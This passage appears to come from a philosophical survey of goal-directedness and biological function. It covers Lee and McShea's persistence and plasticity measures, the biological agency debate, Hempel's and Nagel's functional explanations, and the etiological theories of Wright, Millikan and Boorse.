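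Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position every half second and divided the channel into eleven bands. In one band near the middle, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.27%) went toward the attractant, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. In nine of the bands, persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bands at the two ends gave about 0 and 0.16, probably because the recordings there had lost some tracks more often than others.

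These numbers depend on how often someone compares the bacteria's positions, so a persistence score means little without the time interval. Suppose each move had an independent 52% chance of going the right way, and someone compared positions only after every 101 moves. About 66% of the comparisons would show progress, and persistence would be about 0.3 instead of 0.04, even though the bacteria would be swimming exactly as before.

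To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary finish line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.40, so plasticity was 0.71. With a finish line nearer the attractant, the slope was 1.99 and plasticity was 0.50. Leaving out the other bacteria probably biased the slope, though Lee and McShea saw no reason to think so. A bacterium that takes a long, winding path is more likely to leave the recording before it finishes, especially if it started far away. Leaving it out makes the slope shallower and the plasticity higher. Recording the same bacteria without attractant would show how much this matters.

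### A finger on a warm plate

In the other demonstration, a person searched by touch for a heat source hidden at random under a metal plate. The plate had a grid drawn on it, 17 units by 9, with each unit about 2.5 centimeters long. In each of 40 runs, the person started at the center, moved one finger along the grid lines, and stopped on reaching the heat.

On average, the person began to feel the heat about four units away. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that distance, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from four to twelve units away. One might have expected the second range to be close to zero, since the person usually had no heat to follow there. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the plate and tended to turn back from its edges toward places not yet searched. They suggest that a better value of *R* could correct for this. But searching new places is a sensible way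 to find hidden heat, so the correction would remove some of the person's goal-directed behavior from the measurement.

The slope for the person was 5.67, giving a plasticity of 0.18. The grid accounts for part of this low score. A source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line, but the finger needs at least seven steps to reach it.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
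| Persistence | About 0.04 in most bands | 0.39 to 0.48 within range of the heat, 0.09 to 0.26 from four to twelve units away |
| Slope of path length against starting distance | 1.40 or 1.99 | 5.67 |
| Plasticity | 0.71 or 0.50 | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea take these results to suggest that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse. But they warn that comparing scores from such different experiments is not meaningful, which weakens this evidence. It is fairer to compare the bacteria with themselves. Their persistence was about 0.03 in the bands just beyond each of the two finish lines, but their plasticity differed considerably.

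Persistence counts moves and ignores their length, so a system can score high on persistence and low on plasticity, or the reverse. Suppose one system repeatedly takes nine steps of 1 centimeter toward its goal and then one step of 8 centimeters away. Nine in ten of its moves are toward the goal, so its persistence is 0.8, but it travels 17 centimeters for every centimeter of progress, so its plasticity is only 0.06. Another system alternates steps of 9 centimeters toward the goal with steps of 1 centimeter away. Its persistence is 0 because half its moves go the wrong way, but it travels only 10 centimeters for every 8 of progress, so its plasticity is 0.8. Lee and McShea suggest that a later version of the persistence measure could weight moves by length.

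### What the measures take for granted

An observer must decide where the goal is before counting good moves. When a bacterium is far from the attractant, a move toward one finish line is also a move toward the other, and toward the reservoir beyond both, so its persistence is the same whichever of these is the goal. The measure can show that the bacteria are not heading for the other end of the channel, but it cannot distinguish between goals that lie in the same direction. Nor can it show whether the bacteria are seeking this particular chemical or food. They cannot digest the chemical, so their case is much like that of the frog that snaps at dark pellets.

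Lee and McShea propose no threshold score for goal-directedness, and they intend the measures only for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed. The restriction is necessary because a marble released in a bowl of honey would creep straight to the bottom and score 1 on both measures, far above the bacteria. So the results show that goal-directed systems can differ in how goal-directed they are, but not that having a goal at all is a matter of degree.

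The measures also apply only when the goal stays in roughly the same place and attracts the system. As they stand, they do not cover a rabbit running from a fox or a torpedo following a turning ship.

### Does the surrounding field do the directing?

McShea thinks goal-directed systems are persistent and plastic because each moves inside a larger "field" that directs it, though the measures do not depend on this theory. For the bacterium, the field is the gradient of attractant. For someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. The field extends well beyond the system, so it can still guide a system that has been knocked off course or has started from somewhere else.

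Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, use the theory to explain how a system can be free to fail in a world where every event follows from earlier ones. They use the analogy of a balloon full of helium. As the balloon drifts around a room, it carries the atoms with it and determines their average position, but each atom can be anywhere inside. Physical laws may fix every collision, yet the atom is free with respect to the balloon. Similarly, a field can guide a bacterium toward food without determining each turn, so some bacteria never reach it.

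The heated-plate experiment gives this theory some support, since the person's persistence was higher within range of the heat. But the field alone cannot determine where a system goes, since the torpedo with reversed wires turns away from a ship in the same field of sound that guides an ordinary one toward it. Levin and Resnik (2026) argue similarly in *Mind Everywhere* that, to understand development, biologists also need to know how cells interpret the fields around them. The theory also allows the marble to count as goal-directed, since the bowl can be treated as its field. Babcock and McShea may not object to this, since they accept that some purely physical systems are goal-directed.

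### Do people discover goals or project them?

Anyone who uses Lee and McShea's measures has to choose what to count. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, a biologist studying its search for food has to correct for the effect of light, and vice versa. The results are still objective, because once the biologist has chosen, how often the bacterium moves toward the food is a fact about the bacterium. It is harder to say whether anything in the bacterium makes one of these outcomes its goal.

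Mayr, Nagel and most of the other theorists were realists about goals, who assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property and that their task was to say what it consists in. Okasha gives three reasons for considering the alternative, that people project goals onto nature. First, biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" outside neuroscience and psychology, although they often use "function". Second, the supposed examples work in very different ways, so knowing how a salmon finds its home stream does not explain how a salamander regrows a leg. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and scientists and philosophers may share this tendency.

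The contrast between salmon and salamanders proves less than Okasha suggests. The calculation of how delayed correction causes overshooting applies to any system that corrects itself using old information, whatever it is made of. But it does not apply to behavior without feedback, such as a snake's strike, so it does not unify all the cases that theorists have called goal-directed. The psychological evidence is also inconclusive, because a tendency to see goals where there are none does not show that no system has them.

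Okasha concludes that realism is defensible only if goal-directed systems share an internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal. He doubts that the shared feature could be behavioral, because people often adopt a goal briefly and then drop it. Someone who set out for the library, changed their mind and went home would score low on both of Lee and McShea's measures, but would still have meant to go to the library.

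Realism is easier to defend for animals that seem to represent what they want. When a predator approaches its young, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau found that the display changes with the predator's position and movement, and argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the predator away. The rats that pressed a lever less after they developed an aversion to the food it delivered are perhaps a better case.

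Some people who think that observers project goals onto systems conclude that goals have no place in science and that biologists should stop attributing them. Others consider goals a useful fiction. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say that the bees eating the eggs want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true. He still defends this way of talking in evolutionary biology, because it treats an organism's traits as serving one overall end, survival and reproduction, and they usually do.

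The fiction fails when an organism's traits serve different ends. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The genes benefit because more of the male's offspring inherit the X, but the male produces far fewer sperm. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant or the fly did served its own reproduction would misunderstand both cases.

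This makes the fiction less dependent on the observer than it seems. If treating an ant as an agent works well for healthy ants and badly for infected ones, the fiction's usefulness reflects a real difference between them. However, the real fact here is that the ant's traits evolved to work together, which doesn't imply that the ant contains a goal.

### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers now make the stronger realist claim that all organisms, including those without nervous systems, are agents. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency in 2022 as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its own structures and activities as conditions change. They argued that the concept of agency fills gaps left by gene-centered explanations.

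*Biological agency* (2025), by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, criticizes this movement and distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness. One occurs only in animals with complex nervous systems, which can represent goals, and the other is adaptation, which natural selection explains. They think this leaves nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals for "agency" to explain. If someone says a wound heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing, biologists can't vary the agency to test whether healing stops. They learn more by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells.

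They also argue that nobody can identify a simple organism's goals without considering selection. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they become anemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males lived longer when experimenters kept them from mating. The behavior looks self-destructive, and the only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to check whether males that behave this way have more offspring.

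DiFrisco and Gawne reject definitions based on persistence and plasticity because animals reliably tend toward death, and gravity reliably keeps them near the ground, but neither dying nor staying near the ground is their goal. Gravity is a fair counterexample, like the marble. Death is a weaker one because it fails Nagel's test of persistence. If a surgeon repairs a failing heart, the patient's body does not compensate by changing in some other way that leads to death.

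Some defenders of agency argue that because human minds evolved gradually, bacteria must have a little of what people have. DiFrisco and Gawne object that the wingless dinosaurs from which birds evolved could not fly a little, and that saying they could would not help explain how flight evolved. This is a good reply to the argument from evolution, but it does not affect Lee and McShea's measurements, which show that bacteria move toward an attractant slightly more often than away from it and imply nothing about bacterial minds.

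The claim that goal-directedness in simple organisms is just adaptation goes too far. A stag's antlers are an adaptation, but they do not pursue anything. The science writer Philip Ball makes a related objection in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He points out that natural selection produced eyes, but nobody could explain how they work without optics and neuroscience. Similarly, selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but not which way a particular hare will turn. Ball regards agency as a real phenomenon that arises from physical mechanisms, as melting arises from the behavior of molecules.

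Ball is right that explaining where a capacity came from does not explain what it is. But he also concedes much of what DiFrisco and Gawne wanted, because he treats agency as something mechanisms explain, not as an alternative to them. Sultan, too, told Quanta Magazine that there was nothing "spooky" in her view and that agency results from natural physical processes. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the word "agency" is useful. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that an adequate account must give agency a place among causes and show that explanations need it. Ball hopes that a general theory will meet the second requirement by showing what the decisions of foxes, hares and single cells have in common, but no such theory exists yet.

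Both sides also claim support from a short film of two moving triangles and a circle, made in 1944 by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Most viewers describe a story, such as a large triangle bullying a small one. DiFrisco and Gawne treat this as evidence that people see goals where there are none. Ball answers that the viewers detect real goals but attribute them to the shapes instead of the filmmakers, who designed the movements to suggest a story. He is right about the film, but his answer does not help realists much. If people can attribute the filmmakers' goals to a triangle, they can also attribute a goal to a bacterium that has only a history of selection.

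Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They separate whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether it is useful to describe it as having them. They count something as a candidate if it would maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal surroundings. Single-celled organisms, most animals and a hive of bees meet this condition, but genes and kidneys do not. A kidney would soon die without a blood supply.

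On this test, the goal of keeping the blood's water content steady belongs to the animal rather than the kidney, which seems reasonable. But self-maintenance does not seem enough for having a goal. A forest fire keeps itself going and spreads, and Bourrat and Barron exclude such cases only by restricting the test to biology. They are more persuasive when they discuss the usefulness of describing a system by its goal. Such a description can be brief and suggest hypotheses, but it can also mislead, as it did with the hunting spider that seemed to plan its detours.

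Levin and Resnik hold that a system has a goal if methods from fields such as control theory and behavioral science help people predict and control it. They say that detecting agency depends on the observer, since someone with the wrong methods may miss it. But their view is more realist than it sounds, because whether a method works depends on the system as well as the person using it.

Levin and Resnik treat large results from small interventions as evidence of a goal. In one experiment they cite, a 24-hour treatment set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in an animal. The experimenters did not have to control each cell, which Levin and Resnik take as a sign that the cells themselves were pursuing a goal. However, a small trigger is not enough, because a skier can set off an avalanche without controlling each lump of snow. It would be better evidence if the growing tissue still formed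 a leg after the experimenters interfered with it.

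## Does saying what something is for explain why it is there?

Most people would say that an animal's legs are for walking, and that this is at least part of why it has them. Biologists talk the same way about hearts and gills. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers of science asked whether such statements explain why a part is present, and their answers depended on what they thought counted as an explanation.

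### Explaining by laws

The standard account of explanation came from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*. They held that one explains an event by deriving a description of it from general laws and conditions that held beforehand or at the time. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops slightly and then rises fast. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. It rises because the mercury, once the heat reaches it, expands more than the glass did. The conditions here are the hot water and the make-up of the thermometer, and the laws concern how heat spreads and how materials expand.

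Hempel and Oppenheim required that the description of the event follow logically from an explanation's premises, that the derivation depend on the laws, and that the premises be testable and true. They added that a complete explanation could have been used to predict the event. A burst tire does not completely explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tire alone. Hempel noted in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that people often call this the covering-law model.

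Human purposes fit the model fairly easily. If a woman goes to a shop because she wants bread and thinks the shop sells it, her desire and belief exist before the trip and can be among its prior conditions. A heart has no motives, so its purpose needs a different treatment. Hempel and Oppenheim considered the idea that an organism would not survive without the part, but thought its meaning would be hard to state precisely. Hempel tried to state it eleven years later.

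### Hearts and artificial pumps

In *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959), Hempel discussed the statement that the heartbeat has the function of circulating the blood. "Function" cannot simply mean "effect", since the heartbeat also produces sounds. Hempel proposed that circulation is the function because it supplies nutrients and removes waste, which the organism needs in order to work properly. As Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, recounts, Hempel then asked whether this could explain, by the standard of the covering-law model, why the heart is there. Applied to a dog, the argument would be:

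1. The dog is now functioning adequately in its setting.
2. A dog functions adequately in that setting only if its blood circulates.
3. If the dog had a beating heart, its blood would circulate.
4. Therefore, the dog has a beating heart.

The conclusion does not follow. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the dog's blood circulates, but premise 3 is about only one thing that would make it circulate. Similarly, a wet street does not prove that it rained, even though rain would make the street wet. If an artificial pump were keeping the dog alive, all three premises could be true and the conclusion false.

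Philosophers use the term "functional equivalents" for different things that could do the same job, and these are common in nature. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) describes three ways in which desert plants survive drought. Cacti store water in barrel-shaped stems and have spines instead of leaves. Other plants stay leafless until it rains. Still others sprout, flower and make seeds within the few weeks when there is water, and their seeds lie dormant for the rest of the year. So a plant's survival in the desert does not imply that it stores water in its stem.

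If blood never circulates unless something makes it circulate, it follows only that a dog with circulating blood has a heart or something else that does the same job. A vet who could list every possible circulator and rule out all but the heart could conclude that the dog has a heart. But that requires information about what else is in the dog, which the heart's function does not supply.

Hempel also considered a stronger third premise, that the dog's blood would circulate *only if* the dog had a beating heart. This makes the argument valid, but the premise is false, because surgeons use artificial pumps to keep blood moving. Cummins presents this as a dilemma, since the weaker premise leaves the argument invalid and the stronger one is usually false.

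### Nagel's translation

Ernest Nagel chose the stronger premise. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he argued that a statement about function is a compressed argument about necessary conditions. Such a statement, in his general form, credits a part with making some process possible for a system that is organized in a certain way and placed in a certain environment. Ayala works through the example of gills, whose function is respiration:

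- Fish with the usual anatomy respire in water that contains dissolved oxygen.
- If such fish had no gills, they would not respire, even in that water.
- Therefore, such fish have gills.

Nagel thought that translating a statement about function into one about necessary conditions changes only the emphasis. "The function of gills is respiration" emphasizes what gills do for the fish, while "fish respire only if they have gills" emphasizes what respiration requires. For Nagel, the two differed roughly as "Ann is taller than Ben" differs from "Ben is shorter than Ann". If he was right, biologists can go on talking about functions without assuming that nature contains purposes of a kind unknown to physics.

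Nagel replied to the objection that something else could perform the same function by saying that, as far as anyone knows, green plants do need chlorophyll for photosynthesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he was interested in actual living systems, not in everything that is logically possible. But some actual living systems have artificial hearts, so even among them a natural heart is not always needed to pump blood.

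One could defend Nagel by restricting the claim to normal circumstances, since a vertebrate on which no surgeon has operated does need a heart for circulation. Cummins replies that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, yet he doesn't need it for this in normal circumstances, because his right kidney would be enough. It would be strange to conclude that the left kidney has no function, because donating the right kidney would then give the left one a function it had never had.

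The translation also has trouble with useless effects. A heart is at least as necessary for the thumping sound as it is for circulation, because an artificial pump can move blood without thumping. If having a function meant only being necessary for something, thumping would be a better candidate for the heart's function than pumping. Nagel avoided this by counting only effects that contribute to a goal of the larger system, such as survival. His account of functions therefore depends on his account of goals, and the dispute over marbles and pendulums affects both.

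Even with this restriction, a normally useless effect can sometimes help. Garson mentions a patient whose heart sounds alert a doctor to a life-threatening problem. The sounds contribute to the patient's survival, but few people would call them a function of the heart. Nagel could reply that only what hearts *normally* contribute should count. This sensible reply would also work for the left kidney, which normally helps to clean the blood even though the body could manage without it. However, it replaces "is necessary for" with "contributes to", and we cannot derive that something is there from the fact that it would contribute. Nagel's translation could then give the right functions, but it would no longer explain why the parts are present.

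### Deriving is not explaining

Suppose the translation had none of these problems and photosynthesis really did require chlorophyll. Cummins argues that deriving the presence of chlorophyll from photosynthesis would still not explain why the plant contains it, just as deriving a building's height from its shadow does not explain the height. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the shadow on level ground is 20 meters long, it follows that the building is 20 meters high. The premises are true and testable, and the derivation uses a law about how light travels, but the shadow is not the reason the building is that high.

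This is a strong objection, and it counts against the covering-law model as well as against Nagel. An argument that reasons from an effect back to its cause can meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements without explaining anything. A prediction can also rest on such reasoning without explaining what it predicts, so Braithwaite's point that goals help people predict behavior does not show that goals explain it.

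Cummins thinks that philosophers mistook an inference for an explanation. People infer that a plant contains chlorophyll because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of its photosynthesis. The chlorophyll therefore explains the photosynthesis, not the other way around. Such inferences are still useful in research. In *What Functions Explain*, McLaughlin (2000) gives the example of a biologist who knows that cells convert energy and therefore looks for a structure that does it. He considers this use of functions uncontroversial.

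With artifacts, by contrast, saying what a part is for can explain why it is there. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece in the middle, a good answer is that the piece casts a shadow that shows the time. Cummins accepts this as a genuine explanation because it gives the reason why somebody put the piece there. Strictly, the maker's belief about the shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains why the piece is there, so this is the same kind of explanation as the one for the woman's trip to buy bread.

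Cummins then imagines that nobody made the sundial. A fragment of stone fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic of the zodiac, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time may well be its function now, but that does not explain how it got there. So a thing can have a function that does not explain its presence, though functions might still explain the presence of some natural things.

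Ayala thinks that in biology, saying what something is for does explain why it is there. Although he largely accepts Nagel's translation, he argues that a teleological account of gills also implies that gills came to exist *because* they serve respiration. "Fish respire only if they have gills" does not imply this, so the translation loses more than emphasis. Ayala relies on natural selection to make the additional claim true, and Larry Wright later built his answer to Hempel around a similar idea. A fish does not have gills because of its own breathing, but it may have them partly because its ancestors breathed with theirs. If Ayala and Wright are right, Cummins was too quick to call a part's function causally irrelevant to its presence.

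### Eliminating without translating

Wright had earlier attacked the whole project of translating teleological language into causal language in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*. There he took up the philosopher John Canfield's division of such translations into two types. "Target" translations, such as Braithwaite's, are modeled on a torpedo homing in on a ship or a cat chasing a mouse. "Furnace" translations, such as Nagel's, are modeled on a house with automatic heating.

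Wright's main example is the mating of Siamese fighting fish. One could describe every movement of the two fish as changes in the positions of colored shapes, without using the word "mating". If those movements never led to offspring, and some other movements did, the description would be just as accurate, but the fish would not be mating. So Wright is right that describing the shapes is not equivalent to describing the fish as mating. However, one could add that such movements usually lead to offspring, which is a fact about causes and effects. The example therefore shows that a record of one pair's movements is not enough, but it does not rule out a fuller description in terms of causes and effects.

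Morton Beckner reached a more moderate conclusion in *Function and Teleology* (1969). He thought that scientists could describe in other terms anything they describe teleologically, but that the new descriptions would not be translations, because they would use different concepts that sorted the parts of an organism differently. Beckner admitted that he did not see how to prove this, but it is plausible for many biological terms. For example, "wing" covers structures of skin, feathers and chitin. A biologist who classified parts only by their materials could describe each of these structures fully without ever grouping them together.

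Wright also argued that determinism should not be part of the definition of goal-directed behavior. Braithwaite and Nagel both required that the state of a goal-directed system and its surroundings determine what happens next. But if a rat in a maze had three open routes to the food, and a truly random event in its brain decided which one it took, one could reliably predict that it would reach the food, though no law would allow anyone to predict its route. Its behavior would still be plastic and persistent. It could also still be explained causally, because something in the rat must keep it from settling on a blocked route, and that part of the process need not be random.

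### Charles Taylor's laws

The boldest opponent of translation was the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticized the cyberneticians). In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he attacked behaviorism, which tried to explain what people and animals do by connecting stimuli with responses. He argued that some behavior obeys teleological laws that have no non-teleological laws beneath them. Under these laws, an act occurs because it is required for an end.

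An ordinary causal law connects two things that one can identify separately, such as a rise in temperature and the expansion of mercury. Under a teleological law, an act occurs when it is needed for a goal, so one cannot state the condition for the act without mentioning both the act and the goal. This does not involve backward causation, because whether climbing a tree would get an animal some fruit depends on where the animal, the tree and the fruit are now.

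Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, restates the idea more exactly. Let *G* be the goal and *a* any act. An animal is "*a*/*G*" if it is so situated and constructed that doing *a* would soon bring about *G*. The law is then:

For any act *a*, if the animal is *a*/*G* and is able to do *a*, it does *a*.

If the goal is eating, the animal kills when killing would get it food and climbs when climbing would.

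As it stands, this law has a problem with functional equivalents. If a rat could reach its food by going left or by going right, it is *a*/*G* for both acts, and the law implies that it does both. Charles Taylor's own word, "required", avoids the contradiction, but his law then doesn't apply, because neither turn is required if either would do. At most, one could derive that the rat will take one of the two routes. Hempel's argument had a similar conclusion, that the dog has a heart or something that does the same job.

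Bennett points out another problem. He could arrange to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. This would then be the act required for food, but no animal would do it without some sign that it would work. He therefore changes the condition so that the animal does *a* if it has *registered* that it is *a*/*G*, meaning that it somehow has this information.

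### Can such a law be restated causally?

In one sense, a teleological law need not be restated to fit the covering-law model, because it already gives a prior condition and a result. It is harder to say whether the same condition could be described without mentioning the goal.

Two generalizations about a torpedo that homes on sound work well in open water: it turns whichever way is required to hit the ship, and it turns toward the side where the sound is louder. If the ship's crew drops a noisy decoy, the torpedo turns toward the decoy, and only the generalization about sound still holds.

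Bennett proposes a test of this kind for animals. Suppose an animal seems to do whatever will get it away from leopards. It may only be making one kind of movement whenever it detects one kind of smell. To find out, an observer should look at cases where there are other signs of a leopard, or where escape requires a different movement. If a single rule about smells and muscles covers all the cases, it should replace the rule about leopards, because it uses more basic concepts. If the rule about leopards holds where the rule about smells fails, the observer is justified in keeping it.

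The behavior of the lever-pressing rats suggests that the result can change within one animal's life. The rule "the sight of the lever makes the rat press" was inadequate while their pressing still depended on whether they wanted the food, but it would have worked quite well once pressing had become a habit.

A law can pass Bennett's test and still be reducible in Charles Taylor's sense, because many causal rules together might cover what no single rule could. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, the physiologist Denis Noble (2022) recalls objecting to Charles Taylor in 1967 that his theory seemed to allow differences in behavior with no corresponding difference in the nervous system, which a physiologist could hardly accept. Charles Taylor replied that the theory did not require this. Each piece of behavior *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃ might have its own neural event *E*₁,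 *E*₂, *E*₃, and yet only the series of behaviors might form a pattern that explained anything. The neural events could look like a disordered list.

Macfarlane's rats illustrate the reply. When they waded through the maze instead of swimming, their muscles and nerves must have worked quite differently, but both times they were going to the food. A physiologist could list the neural events for swimming, wading, running and climbing. But to decide what else belonged on the list, they would have to ask which movements would get the rat to its food.

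Noble answered that the dispute had then become conceptual, not empirical. He seems to have been half right, since experiments can show whether a short list of causal rules covers an animal's behavior, as Bennett's test does, but not whether a very long list should count as a restatement of the law or as a failure to find one. By granting that every piece of behavior has a neural counterpart, Charles Taylor had also given up the most exciting reading of his claim, that an animal's behavior depends on something physiology leaves out.

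Bennett's idea of registration weakens the claim further. If an animal acts only on what it has registered, its act depends on a state it is already in, and the act can occur even when it would not bring about the goal. A rat that has registered that food lies to the left will turn left even after an experimenter has moved the food. In a given rat, this state is presumably a condition of the brain, and a physiologist could in principle trace how it leads to the turn. Another rat, or an octopus, might register the same fact in a physically different way, so the causal account of one animal might not apply to another.

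## Is a trait's function the effect it was selected for?

Larry Wright thought that saying what something is for does explain why it is there, and in a 1973 article he turned this idea into a definition. On his account, the function of *X* is *Z* when two conditions hold:

- *X* is there because it does *Z*.
- *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

Animals have hearts partly because hearts pump blood, but not because hearts thump, so pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not. The definition also covers artifacts, such as the upright piece of a sundial, which the maker put in to cast a shadow.

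Wright needed the second condition, though it looks redundant, for cases like oxygen. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines readily with hemoglobin, the protein that carries it. But combining with hemoglobin is how oxygen gets into the blood, not a consequence of its being there, so Wright did not count this as its function. Its function is to release energy from food, which it can do only once the blood has taken it up.

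Hempel had failed to derive the presence of a heart from its function, because an artificial pump could do the same job. Wright's definition avoids this problem because it only has to identify a cause. Lightning can explain a forest fire even though a match would have started one too.

The present-tense "does" makes Wright's definition awkward. Wright denied that his "because" reduced to a claim about the past, though readers naturally take him to mean that hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped. Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) rightly objects that he never explained how what hearts do now could cause them to be here now. Most of his successors have put the definition in the past tense.

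### Wright's account of goals

In 1976 Wright gave a parallel account of goal-directed behavior. A system *S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if:

- *B* tends to bring about *G*.
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

A rat turns left for the sake of food if left turns tend to lead to food and the rat turns left because they do. The evidence for this "because" is a correlation between the rat's turns and what would get it fed. For example, the rat starts turning right when the experimenter moves the food to the right. This correlation is close to plasticity, and it concerns what the rat is disposed to do rather than what earlier rats did.

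The word "tends" allows for occasional failure. For harder cases, Wright accepted substitutes, such as that *B* is the type of thing that brings about *G*. Millikan notices that Wright later seems to need an even looser one, that *B* might easily be mistaken for something that would bring about *G*. That would cover the alchemist, even though nothing he does tends to produce the philosopher's stone. But it relies on the idea of a mistake, which the theory would then have to explain.

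Millikan also asks how often *B* must lead to *G* before it "tends" to do so, and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, yet attracting one is clearly what it is for. In her view, theorists went wrong by starting with successful behavior and stretching their definitions to cover failures. Wright could answer that a display only has to improve the bird's chances. If birds that display find a mate one time in fifty and those that don't never do, the display meets this condition. The answer does not help with the alchemist, whose chances never improve.

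### The leaking hose

The philosopher Christopher Boorse published the best-known objection to Wright's account of functions in 1976. In his example, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Every scientist who tries to seal it breathes the gas and passes out, so the leak remains. The leak meets both of Wright's conditions, since it is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking them out is a consequence of its being there. But hardly anyone would say that knocking out scientists is what the leak is for. Boorse made the same point with obesity, which can make a person less active and so help keep that person obese.

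The gas explains why the leak persists but not how it began. This doesn't distinguish the leak from a heart, because pumping doesn't explain how the first heart began either. A more promising difference is that hearts come from a long line of earlier hearts, some of which worked better than others, while the leak just stayed where it was. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes much of the work since 1973 as a refinement of Wright's idea, and for many philosophers the main refinement was to require selection.

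### Adding selection

In a 1984 book, Millikan defined a "proper function", using "proper" to mean a thing's own. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing *F* if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did *F*, and it exists because they did. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defined a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller 1998) quotes a fuller version of this definition, in which the effect must have helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and must have caused selection of the genes behind the trait. Philosophers call such theories etiological, from the Greek for "cause".

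Zebra stripes show how selection lets an effect explain its own cause. According to Garson, the leading theory is that stripes deter biting flies. Suppose that one zebra in ten has stripes and that, because of the flies, striped zebras leave 1.2 foals for every foal that plain zebras leave. If foals take after their parents, the ratio of striped to plain zebras grows by a factor of 1.2 in each generation. It starts at 1 to 9, and after 25 generations it is

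1.2²⁵ / 9 ≈ 10.6 to 1,

so about 91% of zebras have stripes. A zebra born then has stripes partly because stripes kept flies off its ancestors.

A trait can have a function even if selection has not made it common. About 1% of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and Garson argues that these males' unusual features still have functions.

On this account, the leak in the hose has no function, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that did better than their rivals. Heart sounds are harder to rule out, because the hearts that selection favored for pumping also thumped. Buller explains the difference between pumping and thumping with polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. Bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats are the same bears, so they leave the same number of cubs, but only the warmth helped them survive. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, he says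 there was selection *for* warmth but only selection *of* heaviness. To apply the distinction, biologists must work out how each property affected survival, which they cannot tell from the number of cubs alone.

The same reasoning applies to the frog that snaps at small dark pellets. Swallowing small dark things helped its ancestors only when those things were food. The function of snapping is therefore to get food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has failed to do that.

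### How history explains malfunction

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function. Selection theorists can explain this easily because, as Garson puts it, a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present dispositions.

Defenders of accounts based on present abilities often point out that normal hearts can pump. Millikan objects that this does not explain why an abnormal heart belongs in the same category as normal ones. She thinks it belongs there because it comes from the same line of copying as the hearts that pumped. Resemblance is not enough, since driftwood that looks just like an oar is not an oar. A function is also not always what typical members of a category achieve, because most sperm never fertilize an egg.

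Some things have functions although nothing exactly like them ever did the job before. A can opener built on a new principle has the function of opening cans even if it cannot open them. Millikan says such things have "derived" proper functions, which come from whatever produced them. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, illustrates this with a chameleon on a shade of green that none of its ancestors encountered. Its matching skin color has the function of hiding it because selection acted on the mechanism that matches skin to background, though never on that particular color.

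Millikan adds that people who try to define purpose by present dispositions end up relying on history anyway. A mouse is disposed to escape from cats, but not underwater or without oxygen, so they have to add "under normal conditions". These cannot be the average conditions for mice, because if someone threw all the mice but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. They cannot be the best conditions either, since those would not include cats. She concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which earlier mice survived by escaping.

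This is a good argument against the view that present dispositions determine what a mouse is *supposed* to do. It is weaker against Braithwaite, who could list the circumstances in which a mouse escapes without calling any of them normal.

"Supposed to" also means less here than it usually does. For Millikan, a norm is any standard from which things can depart, as people's heights depart from the average. So saying that a kidney is malfunctioning, in this sense, doesn't imply that anyone ought to repair it.

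### A double with no history

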